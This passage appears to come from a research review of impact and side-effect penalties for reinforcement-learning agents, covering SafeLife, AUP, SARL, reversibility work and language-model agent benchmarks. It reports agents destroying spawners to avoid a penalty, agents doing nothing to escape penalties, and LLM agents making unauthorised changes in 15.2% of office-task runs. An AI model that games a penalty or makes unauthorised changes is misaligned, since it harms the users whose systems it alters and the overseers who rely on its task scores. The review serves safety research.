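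The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with those on a copy of the board where the agent did nothing. The program runs both boards for another 1,000 steps and records how often each location contains a green cell, which averages out oscillations and chance. It then calculates the earth-mover distance, the least amount of transport needed to turn one record into the other. Moving a cell by one square adds tanh(1/5), or about 0.20, to the distance, and moving it by five squares adds 0.76. Creating or deleting a cell adds 1.

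Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing. An agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells specifically, so the experiment would no longer test whether the agent can avoid side effects that nobody listed.

### A penalty for every changed cell

The agents were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm that directly adjusts how a neural network chooses actions. Some agents also had a simple impact penalty that used the starting state as its baseline. These agents lose β points when a cell stops matching its starting state and get them back when it matches again. The penalty ignores the agent's own cell and the goal cells.

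This penalty differs only in scale from the starting-state penalty in the conveyor-belt tests, even though the agent incurred that one again at every step. At the discount factor used, 0.97, subtracting β once and adding it back later gives the same discounted total as subtracting 3% of β on every step in between.

The table gives the share of the task that the agents completed, followed by the damage to green patterns as a share of the maximum. The results are averages over 100 test boards, each played ten times.

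| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, still board | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.13 |
| Removal, still board | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.12 |
| Creation, with spawners | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| Removal, with spawners | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.70 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

On still boards, β = 1 was a reasonable compromise. It reduced damage by 40% in the creation task and 30% in the removal task, and the agents completed about a tenth less of their work. At β = 1.5, they completed far less.

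The penalty did much worse on boards with spawners, where new yellow cells keep appearing whatever the agent does and each one adds to the penalty. In the removal task, raising β from 0 to 0.5 increased the disruption of yellow patterns from 0.09, about what chance alone produces, to 0.91. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that such an agent would destroy the spawners to stop them from creating new patterns. This is the same kind of interference seen in Sushi, but this environment was not designed to produce it.

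The penalty reduced performance most on navigation. The agent reached the exit in 64% of runs without a penalty and in 6.7% with β = 0.1. Damage to green patterns did not fall (0.62 without the penalty, 0.65 with it).

### A single learned auxiliary reward

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues replaced the starting-state penalty with AUP. They used only one auxiliary reward, and a program learned it without being told anything about green cells. Training took five million steps in most tasks:

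1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random and stored what it saw. The program used these pictures to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each picture and then tries to reconstruct it. Here it had to compress the whole picture into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward.
2. For the next million steps, a second network learned the Q-values for this reward.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, a new PPO agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty. The Q-network no longer changed, and β rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

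Increasing β slowly let the agent learn the task before side effects were heavily penalised. If the penalty is too large too early, the agent has no time to adapt its behaviour and avoids the penalty by doing nothing.

They compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty, one using PPO and the other DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network. The third used roughly the same starting-state penalty as Wainwright and Eckersley. The fourth was an AUP agent whose auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the picture's pixels instead of the autoencoder's output. Each task used sets of eight randomly generated boards, usually four sets with five training runs per set.

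| Task | AUP: reward compared with PPO | AUP: side effects compared with PPO | Starting-state penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, few green cells | higher | 28% | less reward, similar side effects |
| Removal | about the same | about 75% | less reward, far fewer side effects |
| Creation, more green cells | lower | 63% | less reward, fewer side effects |
| Creation, with spawners | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

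AUP's clearest advantage was on the boards with spawners. Its penalty compares acting with not acting in the current state, so yellow cells that would have appeared anyway don't increase it. On the still boards, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it, the cruder penalty protected the green cells at least as well as AUP did, but its agents earned less reward.

A short proof explains part of this difference in reward. If the agent can get from the state after its action to the state after a no-op within k steps, and back again within k steps, the attainable utilities differ by at most

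```
(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)
```

for any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.97, the limit is 4.7 for a change that takes five steps to undo and 33 for one that the agent can't undo. After multiplying by β = 0.1, the penalties are at most 0.47 and 3.3. An agent can therefore push a crate aside at little cost, while the starting-state penalty treats the moved crate like any other changed cell.

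The random weighted sum of pixels was a weaker auxiliary reward. It gave only small reductions in side effects on the still boards. With spawners, however, it matched the main AUP agent's reward and removed 48% of PPO's side effects. (One sentence in the paper lists it among the agents that did "extremely poorly" there, which contradicts these figures.)

### Where the method was fragile

Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on the easiest creation task, then varied them on the same task. The agent was more cautious with a final β of 0.5 than with the default of 0.1. They also tried 1 and 5, and the agent stopped moving entirely as β rose. The workable range therefore extended to at most about ten times the default, and they tried no values below the default.

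In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked well and more than two worked poorly, although in the small gridworlds extra auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects without harming the task. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable utility of most rewards, which would explain why one is enough. They do not know why four or eight work worse. One possible cause is poor training of the auxiliary networks, since they found that rewards built from a richer compression of the picture were harder to learn.

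The results also varied with the random set of boards. In the main comparison, AUP caused 28% as many side effects as PPO on the easy creation task. In the later test of settings, the default version caused just over half as many as PPO and earned 98% of PPO's reward. Agents trained on more boards tended to cause more side effects, but even the worst version of AUP caused fewer than PPO for every number of boards, including when every run took place on a new board. The main comparison tested agents on the same eight boards they had trained on, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar boards.

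AUP sometimes earned more task reward than an agent without a penalty. This is possible because the proof that raising β can't increase the best policy's task return applies only to perfectly trained agents, and these agents were far from perfectly trained. On the easy creation task, AUP also learned faster once its penalised training began. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have acted like reward shaping and guided the agent towards the task, but they did not test this explanation.

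The method still requires a no-op action, and it may miss effects far from the agent if they don't change what the agent can do. The penalty also affects only what the agent learns, so the agent can still cause expensive damage during training.

### A separate agent for safety

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, took a different approach in the same environments. They trained one agent on the task and a second, "virtual" agent only to keep side effects low, using SafeLife's step-by-step impact signal as its reward. The task agent's training objective then included a penalty for choosing actions with different probabilities from the safe agent's:

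```
training loss = task loss + β · distance(task agent's probabilities, safe agent's probabilities)
```

The penalty measures how differently the two agents behave in a state rather than what the task agent has done to the board. The designer still needs a measure of side effects to train the safe agent, but can then reuse that agent for other tasks. For example, a safe agent trained on still removal boards could, without further training, guide an agent creating patterns on boards with spawners.

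For SARL, β was 0.01 when an agent trained together with its safe agent and 0.005 when it reused one. The comparison agents used Wainwright and Eckersley's penalty at a weight of 0.3. On still boards, the methods performed similarly. In the removal task with changing patterns, the comparison agent caused few side effects because it did very little, while all the SARL agents learned the task. In the corresponding creation task, SARL agents that reused a safe agent did about as well as the comparison agents, and those trained together with their safe agent did somewhat better.

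The comparison used one weight per method for all four tasks, so the ordinary penalty might have worked with a different weight in the task it failed. Miret and colleagues also kept whichever agent had done best so far on 100 fixed test boards, then reported results on the same boards. This probably makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new boards.

### Robots and irreversible states

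*Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021) used a related penalty to train simulated robots to move objects with an arm while avoiding unnecessary collisions. Robots penalised from the start for disturbing other objects often got stuck with poor behaviour. Letting them learn the task before adding the penalty worked better, which is consistent with the gradual increase in β in SafeLife.

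In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), an agent that enters an irreversible state receives a constant reward slightly below the lowest possible task reward until a person resets the environment. The person also labels recent states as reversible or irreversible. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, all later states are irreversible until the reset, so a binary search over 1,000 steps can find the first one with about ten labels. The penalty is simple because it relies on a person's judgment of what is irreversible instead of a general deviation measure.

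Later work has continued to focus on reversibility. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates from experience how easily an agent can return from a transition, penalises transitions that are hard to reverse, and adds a rollback operation that undoes harmful moves. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) has eight robot-manipulation settings where researchers can adjust how much of the environment is irreversible. Agents that learned without human resets did much worse as irreversibility increased, because they got permanently stuck.

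### Breaking a vat to save a child

Tests of the formula itself have been rare since 2020. Searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found only one deep reinforcement-learning experiment from 2025 or 2026 with a penalty measured against a baseline state. The searches covered side-effect and disturbance penalties, AUP with language models, reachability in robotics and later work on SafeLife. They found no AUP results in SafeLife after 2020, apart from Turner's 2022 dissertation, which includes the earlier results. They did not cover news or the wider web, so unpublished or commercial tests may exist.

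The only experiment is in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, from January 2025. Its setting comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The board is 7 × 5 cells, smaller than SafeLife's. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 points per step. It can smash every vat next to it in one action, to clear a shorter path or free a trapped person.

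Tong and colleagues gave the agent randomly generated auxiliary rewards, as in AUP, and learned a value function Qᵢ for each. The penalty is the average loss in these values compared with doing nothing:

```
penalty(s, a) = (1/N) · Σ max( Qᵢ(s, no-op) − Qᵢ(s, a), 0 )
```

The program computes the altruism bonus by applying the same value functions to the other person's situation and calculating how much the agent's action would improve it. The agent can also become trapped in a vat, so it learns from experience how much being trapped reduces future reward. The combined reward is the task reward minus the weighted penalty plus the weighted bonus.

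They trained DQN agents on six maps, with six runs each. The table shows the share of vats left intact in the last 100 episodes, followed by the share of people rescued on maps with a trapped person.

| Map | Task reward only | With penalty | With bonus | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, nobody trapped | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Basic, person trapped | 0.01 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
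| Person to one side | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| C-shaped, nobody trapped | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| C-shaped, person trapped | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 1.00 |
| Rescue with a detour | 0.97 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 1.00 |

On the basic map with nobody inside the vats, the penalty almost completely protected them. On the basic map with a trapped person, the agent without a penalty rescued the person in 99% of cases, but only because the vat blocked its shortest path. Adding the penalty reduced rescues to nearly zero. A general penalty on lost options can therefore prevent beneficial side effects as well as harmful ones, and in this experiment the agent needed the separate bonus to override the penalty.

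The penalty was less effective on the C-shaped map without people. A third of the vats there still broke on average, although the paper's example path leaves the vat alone. On maps with a trapped person, agents with both terms did about the same as agents with only the bonus. Changing both weights together between 1 and 20 made little difference, except that at 1 the agent broke vats to save time. The experiment compared these agents only with ordinary DQN and an earlier agent designed for empathy, not with AUP or another impact penalty.

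### Language-model agents

Language models that operate software now cause side effects like those the gridworlds were built to imitate. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. They occurred in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal, where a task-completion score would have missed them. The benchmark measures these changes but does not train agents to avoid them.

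*RLVP* trains with a penalty on forbidden actions, but uses no baseline state or deviation measure. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, this training reduced a four-billion-parameter model's violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Its productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per episode, so it did not reduce violations by becoming passive. It solved about 10% of the tasks, compared with 12% for training on the outcome alone, a difference within the variation between runs. The test therefore shows less harmful behaviour in a model that usually fails, but not whether the penalty would hinder one that usually succeeds on this benchmark. One of the paper's two researchers works at Pine AI, a company that builds agents for tasks such as phone calls.

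In simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, models trained with the full method succeeded often and broke almost no rules. Besides the penalty, the full method used rewards for compliant actions and a few initial demonstrations of correct behaviour, and it reduced the penalty once the model complied. Without these rewards and demonstrations, training did not reliably produce models that both finished the task and followed the rules. The rules cover only actions that someone thought to forbid, so they do not provide the general protection an impact penalty is meant to offer.

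Overman and Bayati's calibrated penalty is closer to the original formula, but it does not train the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trains models on examples of actions they must not take. When a request could refer to more than one contact, none of the trained models learned to ask which one the user meant.
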